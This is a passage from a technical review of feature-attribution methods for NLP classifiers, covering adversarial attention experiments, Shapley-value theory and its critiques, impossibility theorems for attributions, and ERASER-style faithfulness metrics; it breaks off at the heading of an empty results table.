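Single attention heads are difficult even to compare across separately trained copies of a model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) follows heads that attend to the preceding token in several copies of the Pythia language models. These heads formed at about the same time in training, but in the 14-million-parameter version they tended to appear in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others. Someone who compared the head with the same number in two copies could conclude that the models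 differed when they were doing the same thing in different layers.

Blaming the explanation method when two equally accurate models get different explanations relies on the model assumption, that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning. But Madhyastha and Jain found that gradients and LIME varied with the seed in much the same way as attention. Methods that work so differently are unlikely to be unstable for unrelated reasons, so at least part of the variation probably comes from the models themselves. Each explanation could then be right about its own model, and it would be a mistake to treat one model's heat map as a fact about the task. If a hospital retrained its diabetes classifier every month, the highlighted words in an old patient's notes could change while the diagnosis stayed the same.

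### Training a model to attend differently

Seeds show how far attention moves by accident. To find out how far it can move on purpose, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete new model *a* to copy the predictions of the base model *b* while attending to different words. For each training text, the new model minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ·KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The TVD term penalises any difference between the two models' predictions. The KL divergence, Σ αₐ·log(αₐ/α_b), becomes large when the new model puts weight on words to which the base model gave almost none. This lowers the loss because the KL term is subtracted. A larger λ makes changing the attention count for more relative to matching the predictions.

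Jain and Wallace ran a separate search for each text, but this model has to use one set of parameters to compute the attention weights for every text, including test texts it never saw in training.

For each dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter tried ten or more values of λ and reported the model with the best F1 among those whose attention had moved by an average JSD of at least 0.4. They also trained models with λ = 0 only to match the original model's predictions. The table shows averages over the test texts for both kinds of model.

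| Dataset | TVD, copying only | JSD, copying only | TVD, adversary | JSD, adversary | F1, base model | F1, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.012 | 0.098 | 0.015 | 0.409 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Anemia | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.481 | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| SST | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.036 | 0.514 | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| IMDB | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.405 | 0.902 | 0.906 |

These are large changes in attention. For a model that put all its weight on one word, a JSD of 0.41 to 0.51 would mean moving roughly 80% to 90% of that weight to another word. Yet the predictions barely changed. Even the models that only copied predictions did so imperfectly, and the adversaries' predictions were off by an additional 0.003 to 0.009. Wiegreffe and Pinter chose the settings by their test results, which may inflate the F1 scores slightly, but not by enough to change the overall result.

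This part of the evidence favours Jain and Wallace, and Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge it. They write that they confirmed that adversarial attention exists for some classification tasks, and that this should give pause to researchers who expect attention to provide the one true interpretation of a model. When they plotted TVD against JSD for increasing values of λ, TVD stayed low on most of the curves until JSD was large, so attention could change a lot before the predictions changed much.

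However, Jain and Wallace's separate searches had made attention look even easier to change, because they moved it more than the trained models did, with less change in the output. The trained IMDB adversary reached a JSD of 0.615 at a TVD of 0.022, but getting to 0.691, almost the maximum, raised the TVD to 0.038 and lowered F1 to 0.888. In one review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the separate search put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread it over several. All the models gave the review a probability of more than 99.8% of being positive. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote in an AIhub article that different weights exist but aren't necessarily as prevalent as others had claimed.

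Diabetes was again an exception, because predictions for patients with the disease got worse almost as soon as the attention shifted. These patients make up only a fifth of the test set, so the averages in the table mostly describe the others. When Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed the average JSD to 0.646, F1 fell to 0.690. This fits Jain and Wallace's idea that a few words strongly indicate diabetes and that the model has to attend to them.

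Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, later trained adversaries of the same kind on seven classification datasets. The most extreme result was on AG News, with a JSD of 0.664 at a TVD of 0.009. A trained model can thus change attention nearly as much as Jain and Wallace's separate searches, but this was on a dataset where uniform weights had barely reduced performance. The JSD was only 0.194 on tweets about drug side effects. On SST it was 0.316, compared with Wiegreffe and Pinter's 0.514 for the same λ, so one training run does not reliably measure how much attention can change.

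Wen and colleagues also tried the method on question answering and natural language inference and report, without giving numbers, that it didn't produce different attention there. These tasks have more possible answers, so the model has more output to match, and finding the right fact in a story is closer to the lookup task on which random attention failed. This explanation is plausible, but failure with one training objective doesn't prove that models with different attention and matching output can't exist for these tasks.

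Concluding from an adversary that attention is unfaithful requires the model assumption. Without it, both heat maps could be accurate, because the adversary's encoder also changed and may have stored the relevant information at other positions. The test does show that nobody can infer a model's attention from its predictions in these tasks. It also shows that developers can train attention to give low weight to tokens that a model uses, so a heat map is weak evidence when the person who supplies it has a reason to hide what the model uses.

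### Attention weights as guides

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the alternative weights were as good as the originals at identifying words that indicate the answer. They built a much simpler classifier that processes each word without information about its neighbours and averages the results using weights supplied from outside. They trained and tested this classifier with several sets of weights, which they called guides. The classifier should do well if its guide emphasises words that indicate the answer.

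The first row below gives the score for calling every text positive. It is calculated from the class sizes and does not come from their paper.

| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: every text called positive | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
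| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the simple classifier did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it even beat the BiLSTM that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained with uniform weights, by 0.753 to 0.706 on Diabetes. This is good evidence that learned attention isn't arbitrary. The classifier usually did poorly with the adversary's weights. On the film reviews, it did worse with them than with uniform weights, and didn't do much better than calling every review positive.

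The Diabetes comparison is not entirely fair, because the adversary that supplied the guide weights performed worse as well as attending differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter used adversaries with λ = 0.001 for the guides, and at that setting the Diabetes adversary's F1 had already fallen to 0.690. The film review comparisons are cleaner, because those adversaries still had F1 scores of 0.815 and 0.905.

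Anemia is the exception, with 0.932 for the adversary's weights and 0.931 for the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that most of the texts are positive and that positive texts contain a few telling words, which an adversary can't easily avoid. They add that this adversary's attention had moved less than the others', with a JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61. That difference seems too small to explain much, since the IMDB adversary's attention had moved only slightly further, to 0.615, yet its weights were far worse guides. Attention also moved substantially in the positive texts, on average. Even if it had moved as far as possible in every negative text, the positive texts would still average about 0.51.

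A simpler possibility is that discharge summaries of over 2,000 tokens repeat the relevant information many times, so very different sets of words can be equally useful. Uniform weights alone scored 0.873. The Anemia adversary made nearly the same predictions as the original model while attending to different words, and its weights were equally useful. Of the models in these experiments, it comes closest to the rival explanation Jain and Wallace had in mind.

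It's less clear that a good guide is a faithful explanation. Suppose a doctor highlighted the important words in each discharge summary without seeing the BiLSTM. The simple classifier would probably do very well with those highlights, even though they wouldn't show how the BiLSTM works. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say the guides capture a measure of importance that doesn't depend on the model. In their talk, they recommended guides for judging how words relate to the output, and adversaries for investigating exclusivity.

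Faithful weights can also produce a low score when used in the simple classifier. If the adversary's encoder has carried the information from "waste" to the hidden state at "was", a high weight on "was" correctly describes the location of the information that model uses. The simple classifier receives only the word "was", which is useless on its own, so its low score would reflect the missing context and not an error in the weights.

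The guides also aren't really free of context, because the BiLSTM reads the whole text before it assigns its weights, for test texts as well as training texts. In a review that contains both "dull" and "brilliant", it might put most of the weight on whichever word matches its own prediction, and the weights would then pass that prediction on to the simple classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg found a similar problem in models that select words for a second model to read. Some of the high scores may therefore come from the BiLSTM's predictions being passed on through its attention weights.

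The guide test measures whether attention weights contain useful information about the task. A positive result is enough to reject the idea that the weights are noise, but it can't show that a particular weight explains a particular prediction.

Wen and colleagues came closer to testing attention against the model itself. They ranked the hidden states in each text by attention weight and grouped states of the same rank across all texts. For each group, they estimated the mutual information between the hidden states and the model's output, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. They then compared the order of these estimates with that of the attention weights, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more influence to the highest weights. The average τ was 0.92 for BiLSTMs with additive attention. For scaled dot-product attention, averaged over three kinds of encoder, it was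 only 0.45.

They repeated this for their trained adversaries, and τ fell by no more than 0.09 on any dataset. The adversaries' attention had moved, but it still gave the most weight to the hidden states that carried the most information about the adversaries' own output. Attention weights can therefore be poor guides to the words of a film review and still reflect the model that produced them quite accurately. This weakens both Wiegreffe and Pinter's use of the guide scores against the adversaries and the inference that attention is unfaithful because it differs. But Wen and colleagues pooled hidden states from many texts, so a high τ doesn't guarantee the right ranking in any one of them. They also note that their analysis doesn't connect the hidden states to the input words that a heat map highlights.

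## What proofs establish about attention, leave-one-out and Shapley values

The experiments on attention tested particular models on particular texts, whereas a proof covers every model that meets its assumptions. But a proof only helps if those assumptions fit the explanation people want. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried to prove which of the usual explanations in natural language processing are Shapley values. Any method that is shown to produce them has the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values, which they call axioms of faithful interpretation.

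### The four conditions

For a payoff function v over a set N of features, Shapley values meet four conditions:

- *Null player*: a feature that never changes the payoff, whichever others are present, gets zero.
- *Symmetry*: two features that always change the payoff by the same amount get equal scores.
- *Additivity*: if a payoff is the sum of two other payoffs, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.
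- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to v(N), the payoff of all the features together.

For each payoff function, only one list of scores meets all four conditions. In the toy review, the payoff is 0.1·fine + 0.3·must·see. Under the first part alone, "fine" gets the whole 0.1. Under the second part alone, "fine" changes nothing and gets zero, while "must" and "see" are interchangeable and split the 0.3 equally. Additivity then gives 0.1 for "fine" and 0.15 each for "must" and "see". Every payoff function is a sum of parts like these, each of which adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, when a certain group of features is present, so the same reasoning determines the scores for any payoff function.

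Additivity is the least obvious of the four. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that satisfies the other three but not additivity. The rule gives null features zero and all other features an equal share. Each word in the toy review would then get about 0.13, although "fine" raises the score by exactly 0.1 whatever other words are present.

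Now suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains "excellent" or "superb", and a review contains both. Removing either word changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives (0, 0). For the Shapley value, whichever word arrives first raises the payoff from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half the orders, so the result is (½, ½). Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use a case like this to argue that leave-one-out misses important features. Other two-word payoffs put the Shapley value in a less favourable light:

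| Payoff | First word alone | Second word alone | Both | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Both words are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| The words cancel out | 1 | 1 | 0 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| The words add up | 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The two words' Shapley values are the same whether either word is enough for the verdict or both are necessary, so an editor can't use them to determine whether cutting "excellent" would change the verdict. When the words cancel out, as "not" and "bad" might in a model that scores how negative a text is, both get zero even though removing either changes the score by 1. Null players, which are features that never change the score, always get zero, but so can features that do change it.

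Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also present uniqueness as an advantage of Shapley values over attention weights, which Jain and Wallace had criticized because very different weights could give the same prediction. An input and a payoff function determine a single set of Shapley values, but a model and a text also determine a single set of attention weights. Choosing another payoff function can change the Shapley values for the same prediction, so uniqueness doesn't satisfy the exclusivity requirement.

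### Attention weights

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's first proposition is that if a model attends to some tokens more than others, there is no payoff function for which its attention weights are Shapley values. We can check this with the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let the payoff of any set of tokens be the sum of their weights:

v(S) = Σ aᵢ over the tokens i in S

Each token then adds its own weight in whatever order the tokens are added, so the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The same construction works for any list of numbers. The proposition is false as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state it.

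Their proof does work for a narrower set of payoffs. They argue from efficiency that the payoff must be the total attention, and assume the model redistributes a missing token's attention among the rest. But efficiency fixes only the payoff of the full set, not of smaller sets. In a classifier with a single set of weights, redistribution would keep the total at one for every non-empty set of tokens. Each of the n tokens would then have a Shapley value of 1/n, which doesn't match uneven attention weights. They say the proof extends easily to attention rollout, but the sum-of-scores payoff is a counterexample there too.

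Neither payoff is the model's prediction, which is what most users want to explain. For Jain and Wallace's classifier, we can calculate how attention relates to Shapley values of the output. Take the score before the final function σ, hold the attention weights fixed, and replace missing hidden states with zeros. The payoff is then a sum with one term per position, so the Shapley value of position t is

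αₜ(θ·hₜ)

In the earlier example of a three-sentence review, these Shapley values are the sentences' contributions to the score, so the sentence with the most attention has a negative value.

The attention weights are proportional to these Shapley values if θ·hₜ is the same at every position. In that case, shuffling the weights also has no effect on the output. Attention could therefore be exactly proportional to the output's Shapley values in the same texts where Jain and Wallace concluded that it didn't matter where the model attended.

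### Attention flow

Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed along with rollout, treats a transformer as a network of pipes. Each token has a node in every layer, and the attention weight between two nodes is the capacity of the pipe that joins them. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow from it to the classification token in the last layer. Rollout gave 0.12 for the earlier path from "must" through "see", but the flow along that path can reach 0.3, the capacity of its narrower pipe.

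Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's second proposition is that attention flows are Shapley values if all the players are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. They calculate the flow once, for the whole network, so blocking a token subtracts its outflow from the total and leaves the other outflows unchanged. This makes the payoff a sum of fixed amounts, so each token's Shapley value is its outflow. But the same construction turned arbitrary attention weights into Shapley values.

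Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, call the connection with Shapley values trivial. They also dispute the claim that tokens in the same layer don't affect each other. In their example, two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third, but the third can pass on only 0.5 in total. Recalculating the flow for each set of tokens gives 0.5 for either token alone and 0.5 for both together. The Shapley values are therefore 0.25 each, as in the case of the two redundant words but at half the size.

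A maximum-flow algorithm could instead send all 0.5 through the first token and nothing through the second, because the total is the same. Metzger and colleagues conclude that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's version may violate symmetry. It would still satisfy symmetry for the payoff calculated from those particular flows, but two tokens with identical connections could get scores of 0.5 and 0 depending only on which maximum flow the algorithm happens to return.

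To avoid this, Metzger and colleagues calculate a separate maximum flow for each token and define the payoff as the sum of these flows. Both tokens in their example then get 0.5, but the payoff becomes 1, twice what the network could carry at once.

Neither version of the payoff is the model's output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't measure whether the prediction is correct, but say that it reflects the model's confidence. It can't when the flow ends at a single classification token, because the total is then exactly one for every text, whether the model is 51% or 99% sure. The pipes into that token have a combined capacity of one, since its attention weights sum to one. Giving each path the flow that rollout calculates for it fills those pipes without overloading any earlier ones.

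An example from Metzger and colleagues shows that attention flow can underrate a token that strongly affects the output. They gave a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa the sentence "John is a good killer", and it assigned a probability of 0.01 to "positive". Adding a smiley raised this to 0.59, so deleting the smiley would have revealed its effect. Attention flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word and gave the smiley little weight, although some individual heads attended to it heavily.

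Unsurprisingly, attention flow often ranks tokens differently from other methods described as Shapley-based. Neely and colleagues found a mean τ of only 0.17 between attention flow and the versions of SHAP they tested.

### Leave-one-out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's third proposition is that leave-one-out scores aren't Shapley values, except in a degenerate case. A feature's leave-one-out score is its contribution when it is added last, which happens in 1/n of all orders of the n features. They reason that if the feature also contributes something in the other orders, its Shapley value must differ from its leave-one-out score.

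However, the other orders could contribute exactly the amount that makes the Shapley value equal the leave-one-out score. Suppose the payoff is the number of words present, v(S) = |S|. Every word adds 1 in every order, so its Shapley value and leave-one-out score are both 1. The two methods agree whenever the payoff is additive, meaning each feature adds the same amount whatever else is present.

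Leave-one-out and Shapley values can agree even when words interact. If any one word alone is worth 0, any two are worth 2 and all three are worth 3, both methods again give each word 1. But this agreement is a coincidence, because Shapley values always sum to the full payoff and leave-one-out scores usually don't when words interact, as in the toy review and the case of the two redundant words. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky are therefore right about most real models, although their proof needs a stronger assumption.

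This doesn't count against leave-one-out, because any list of scores is a Shapley value for some payoff. Being a Shapley value matters only if someone had a good reason to choose that payoff before seeing the scores.

### More than one Shapley value for the same prediction

A model needs a value for every feature, so calculating v(S) from its output requires choosing how to replace the features outside S. One can use a fixed baseline, average over baselines drawn from the data, or average the prediction over cases with the same values for the features in S. The last option gives *conditional* Shapley values, which Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that these choices give such different results that they make the uniqueness theorem meaningless.

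Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which a model's output is y² and it ignores the other feature, x:

| Share of the data | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| About half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About half | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average output is about 2.5, so an explanation of the first case has to divide a difference of 22.5 between x and y. Knowing either that x is 5 or that y is 5 is enough to identify the case, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole 22.5. Averaging over both orders gives conditional Shapley values of 11.25 each. With a fixed baseline of (1, 1), x gets 0 and y gets 24. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that conditional values could lead a fairness auditor to believe that a model used a feature that it did not use.

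The same problem occurs in a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes. The model didn't use seven of its ten features, but all seven got nonzero conditional scores. If tiny measurement errors made every patient's values unique, each feature alone would identify the patient, and all ten would get the same score. Averaging over similar patients helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

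That extreme result comes partly from estimating the averages from a small dataset. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) nevertheless describes conditional values as standard, and the distribution they require as usually unknown.

Filling in missing features independently has a different problem. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. If the known inputs are 2 and 3, the third should be 6, but independent sampling might fill in −1. The model was not trained on any such case, so its output there may be meaningless. *shapr* (2025) makes the same criticism of scores computed this way, which it calls *marginal* Shapley values.

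People can also exploit the impossible inputs to hide a model's bias. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on realistic data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so its explanations made the models look fair.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22", but it is easier when the purpose of the explanation is known. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model takes ethnicity as an input should choose a payoff that assigns zero to unused features. An auditor looking for proxies may want conditional values, because they show how much a feature helps predict the model's output through its links with other features.

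Shapley values also depend on which features count as players. Suppose an applicant's income and district are both necessary for a payoff of 1, so each gets ½. A postcode that always matches the district is then added as a third feature. Under a conditional payoff, knowing the postcode is as good as knowing the district. Income therefore gets 1 in every ordering of the features except those where it comes first, so its value rises to ⅔, while the district and postcode get ⅙ each. If district is the sensitive feature, the redundant column has cut its score by two thirds. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could disagree for this reason.

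Something similar can happen in text. If a tokenizer splits "see" into two pieces, both necessary, three tokens share the 0.3 in the toy review, and the score for "must" falls from 0.15 to 0.1. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider it an advantage that one can treat a group of tokens as a single player. This is useful, but regrouping some tokens can change the scores of all the others.

The software's method of calculation can also affect the result. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. By symmetry, each should get ⅓. Deep SHAP works backwards through the network one step at a time, so its scores depend on the order of multiplication. They are (¼, ¼, ½) if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and (½, ¼, ¼) if it multiplies the last two first. This dependence may be one reason why Neely and colleagues found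 a mean τ of only 0.28 between Deep SHAP and Grad-SHAP.

The usual conditions don't single out one method for continuous inputs either. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, infinitely many methods satisfy them, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline are each the only method that meets a different set of additional conditions. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the point (5, 1) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Here Integrated Gradients divides the total in proportion to the inputs, which Sundararajan and Najmi think looks a little more principled, but someone who wants each feature to be either fully present or fully absent has reason to prefer the Shapley values.

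Some researchers define importance differently and reject Shapley values on that basis. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts a feature as relevant if it appears in at least one minimal rule, meaning a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction and contains nothing unnecessary. The paper proves that an irrelevant feature can have a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero.

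A simple case shows how an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose "excellent" and "superb" each appear in half of all reviews, independently, and the prediction is positive if a review contains either word and negative otherwise. A review contains "excellent" but not "superb". The presence of "excellent" guarantees the result, so the absence of "superb" is irrelevant by this definition. Yet its Shapley value is −⅛, because when nothing else is known about a review, the absence of "superb" makes a positive prediction less likely. The proofs are a good reason not to treat Shapley values as a list of the features that guarantee a decision, but they don't show that the values are wrong about average contributions.

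### Methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain the disagreement between methods without making any one of them the standard. They show that eight methods all approximate the model f near an input with a simpler model g, usually a linear one:

g* = the g that minimises the average loss ℓ(f, g) over a neighbourhood of the input

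The methods differ in their neighbourhoods, and in whether g has to match the model's outputs or its slopes.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Very small random changes | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random changes | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Larger random changes | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | The line from zero to the input | Slopes |
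| Input × gradient | The end of that line nearest the input | Slopes |
| LIME | Copies with some features set to zero, mostly close ones | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | The same kind of copies, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion (leave-one-out) | Changes to one feature at a time | Outputs |

Attention weights aren't among the eight, and DeepLIFT doesn't fit the framework.

Han and colleagues use it to prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the model f is too complex for g to match everywhere, an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood will be inaccurate in another, with an error at least as large as the distance between f and the best possible g.

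In the toy model, for example, leave-one-out gives "must" and "see" 0.3 each. A linear model with these scores is exact for the full review and for the two versions that lack one of these words, but it predicts that deleting both would lower the score by 0.6, when the real fall is 0.3. Other scores would fit that version better and the rest worse. A linear model has an error of at least 0.075 on at least one of the four versions, whatever constant and pair of scores it uses.

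Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that recovers the model when the model is itself linear. Gradients and SmoothGrad pass this test because they return the model's weights. Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP fail it on continuous data because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The test seems too strict, because both kinds of answer are correct, as with the defendant's age and prior offence. Their advice is more useful for text, where keeping or deleting a word is a binary change, which suits LIME, Kernel SHAP and leave-one-out. Replacing a word with one of many others is not a binary change, and none of the eight methods is designed for it.

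They also tested the methods on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country. For each method, they altered the features it had ranked lowest and measured how little the prediction changed. Which methods did best depended partly on how they altered the features. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and input × gradient did best. When they added random noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

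### What users can't infer from a score

People often want to use an attribution to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Kumar and colleagues give a simple case where this fails. A model's output is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, while the average output is 0, so the Shapley value of x is 2. Any change to x would lower this person's output, but they might conclude from the positive Shapley value that raising x would help.

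Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this failure is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A complete method's scores sum to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction over the baseline. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

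Suppose a user looks at the attribution and has to decide which of two ways the model behaves when one feature changes slightly, such as whether its output rises or falls. Specificity is the user's worst chance of being right among all models of the first kind, and sensitivity is the worst chance among all models of the second kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

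A model with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. A complete method must give the feature a score of f(1) − f(0), regardless of the model's outputs between those points. Suppose the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while a second model's rises from 0 to 1.25 at x = 0.75 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both get a score of 1, but increasing x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A third model could match the first near x = 1 but have an output of 5 at the baseline, which would make its score −4. The user's question is only about how the model behaves near the input, but the score also depends on its output at the distant baseline.

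The theorem requires a baseline that extends beyond the small range of changes in question. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. These methods can give the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that two conditions that Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy don't justify a conclusion that users often draw. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival. Sarpong and Commey misleadingly summarize the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions.

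Bilodeau and colleagues prove the result for continuous features and say that it extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't directly cover whether a word is present or absent. Shapley values can mislead in that case too, because words whose effects cancel out get a value of zero, as the table of two-word payoffs shows. The theorem does apply to small changes in a word's embedding, but few people read a heat map to learn about those changes.

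A worst-case theorem also doesn't establish how often the problem occurs. Bilodeau and colleagues address this for a family of simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. They prove that, for the input and baselines they consider, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether a larger value would raise the output and at identifying features with a large effect. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods were close to random guessing. These results suggest that the theorem is relevant to models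 people train in practice.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that we can learn nothing tangible about a complex model from a single explanation unless we can assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. This is too strong for leave-one-out, whose score is the difference between two of the model's outputs, but it is a fair warning against drawing conclusions about other inputs.

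*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Giving "excellent" and "superb" a single joint score of 1 would avoid dividing it between them arbitrarily, but it wouldn't show that either word alone was enough.

Correlated features can also make rankings change when researchers retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof. If two features are identical, for example, one model might use only the first and another only the second, yet both make the same predictions. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. Only declaring a tie avoids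 this conflict. This supports the view that when attributions vary between random seeds, each may be right about its own model.

These results don't rule out several uses of attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly identifies whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. If a loan applicant wants to know whether paying off £2,000 of debt would help, the lender can run the model again with £2,000 less debt and doesn't need to divide the current score among all the features.

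## Removing features and measuring the change in prediction

Another way to test an attribution is to change the input and run the model again. Deleting the words that the attribution ranks highest should change the prediction more than deleting other words. Serrano and Smith applied this idea to the attention weights on hidden states. Most later tests apply it to the words themselves, so attention, saliency and Shapley values can be compared directly.

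### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures that many researchers now use. ERASER is a collection of seven English datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. Suppose an explanation marks a set of words R, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Then

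comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without R)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depends on the marked words. Low sufficiency means those words are enough to support the prediction. Either measure can be negative if the model becomes more confident after part of the text is removed.

If we treat the toy review's score as the probability that it is positive, the two measures disagree about which one-word explanation is better. "Must" is better on comprehensiveness (0.3, compared with 0.1 for "fine"), but "fine" is better on sufficiency (0.3, compared with 0.4 for "must"). These figures are exact, so the disagreement doesn't come from noise.

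An attribution gives every word a score, so one also has to decide how many words to mark. DeYoung and colleagues marked as many as people had marked on average in each dataset. They also used a version that doesn't depend on one cutoff, in which they deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the results:

average comprehensiveness = 1/(K + 1) · Σ [p(full text) − p(text without Rₖ)], for k = 0 to K

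Here K is the number of cutoffs, Rₖ is the set of words above cutoff k, and R₀ is empty. This is the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC. Average sufficiency works the same way, except that one keeps the words in Rₖ and deletes the rest.

Averaging doesn't remove the conflict. The next table shows the effect of deleting or keeping the three toy words one at a time, in three orders. These cover all the cases because "must" and "see" are interchangeable.

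| Order of importance | Average comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Average sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| must, see, fine | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| must, fine, see | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| fine, must, see | 0.225 | 0.25 |

The order with the best comprehensiveness has the worst sufficiency. It puts "fine" second, although leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give "fine" the lowest score. Once "must" is gone, deleting "see" changes nothing, so the quickest way to lower the model's score is to delete "fine" next. AOPC therefore measures how good a deletion order is, and a good deletion order isn't always a good ranking of each word's importance.

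### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the ranking of the words, so multiplying every score by ten would change neither. Yeh and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure called *infidelity* that tests the size of the scores as well. As Shanklin and colleagues set it out, one draws a random change I, subtracts it from the input x, and compares the change in output that the attribution φ predicts with the change that occurs:

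infidelity = average over I of (Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Lower infidelity is better. In the toy model, Iᵢ is 1 if the change deletes word i and 0 otherwise. If each change deletes a single word, leave-one-out has an infidelity of zero by definition, and the Shapley values (0.1, 0.15, 0.15) have an infidelity of 0.015. If the changes instead include all seven ways of deleting one or more words, equally often, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0.026 and the Shapley values 0.013. Leave-one-out does worse here because it counts the joint effect of "must" and "see" twice.

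The choice of changes to the input therefore affects which method scores best. That choice is easy to justify for a user who has a particular change in mind, such as cutting one word, but harder to justify for a general benchmark, which has no such user.

### Results for attention, gradients and LIME

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, simple gradients and LIME on classifiers that combined BERT with a BiLSTM and attention. They also tested random rankings and averaged those results over ten runs. The table gives average comprehensiveness, then average sufficiency.

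| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
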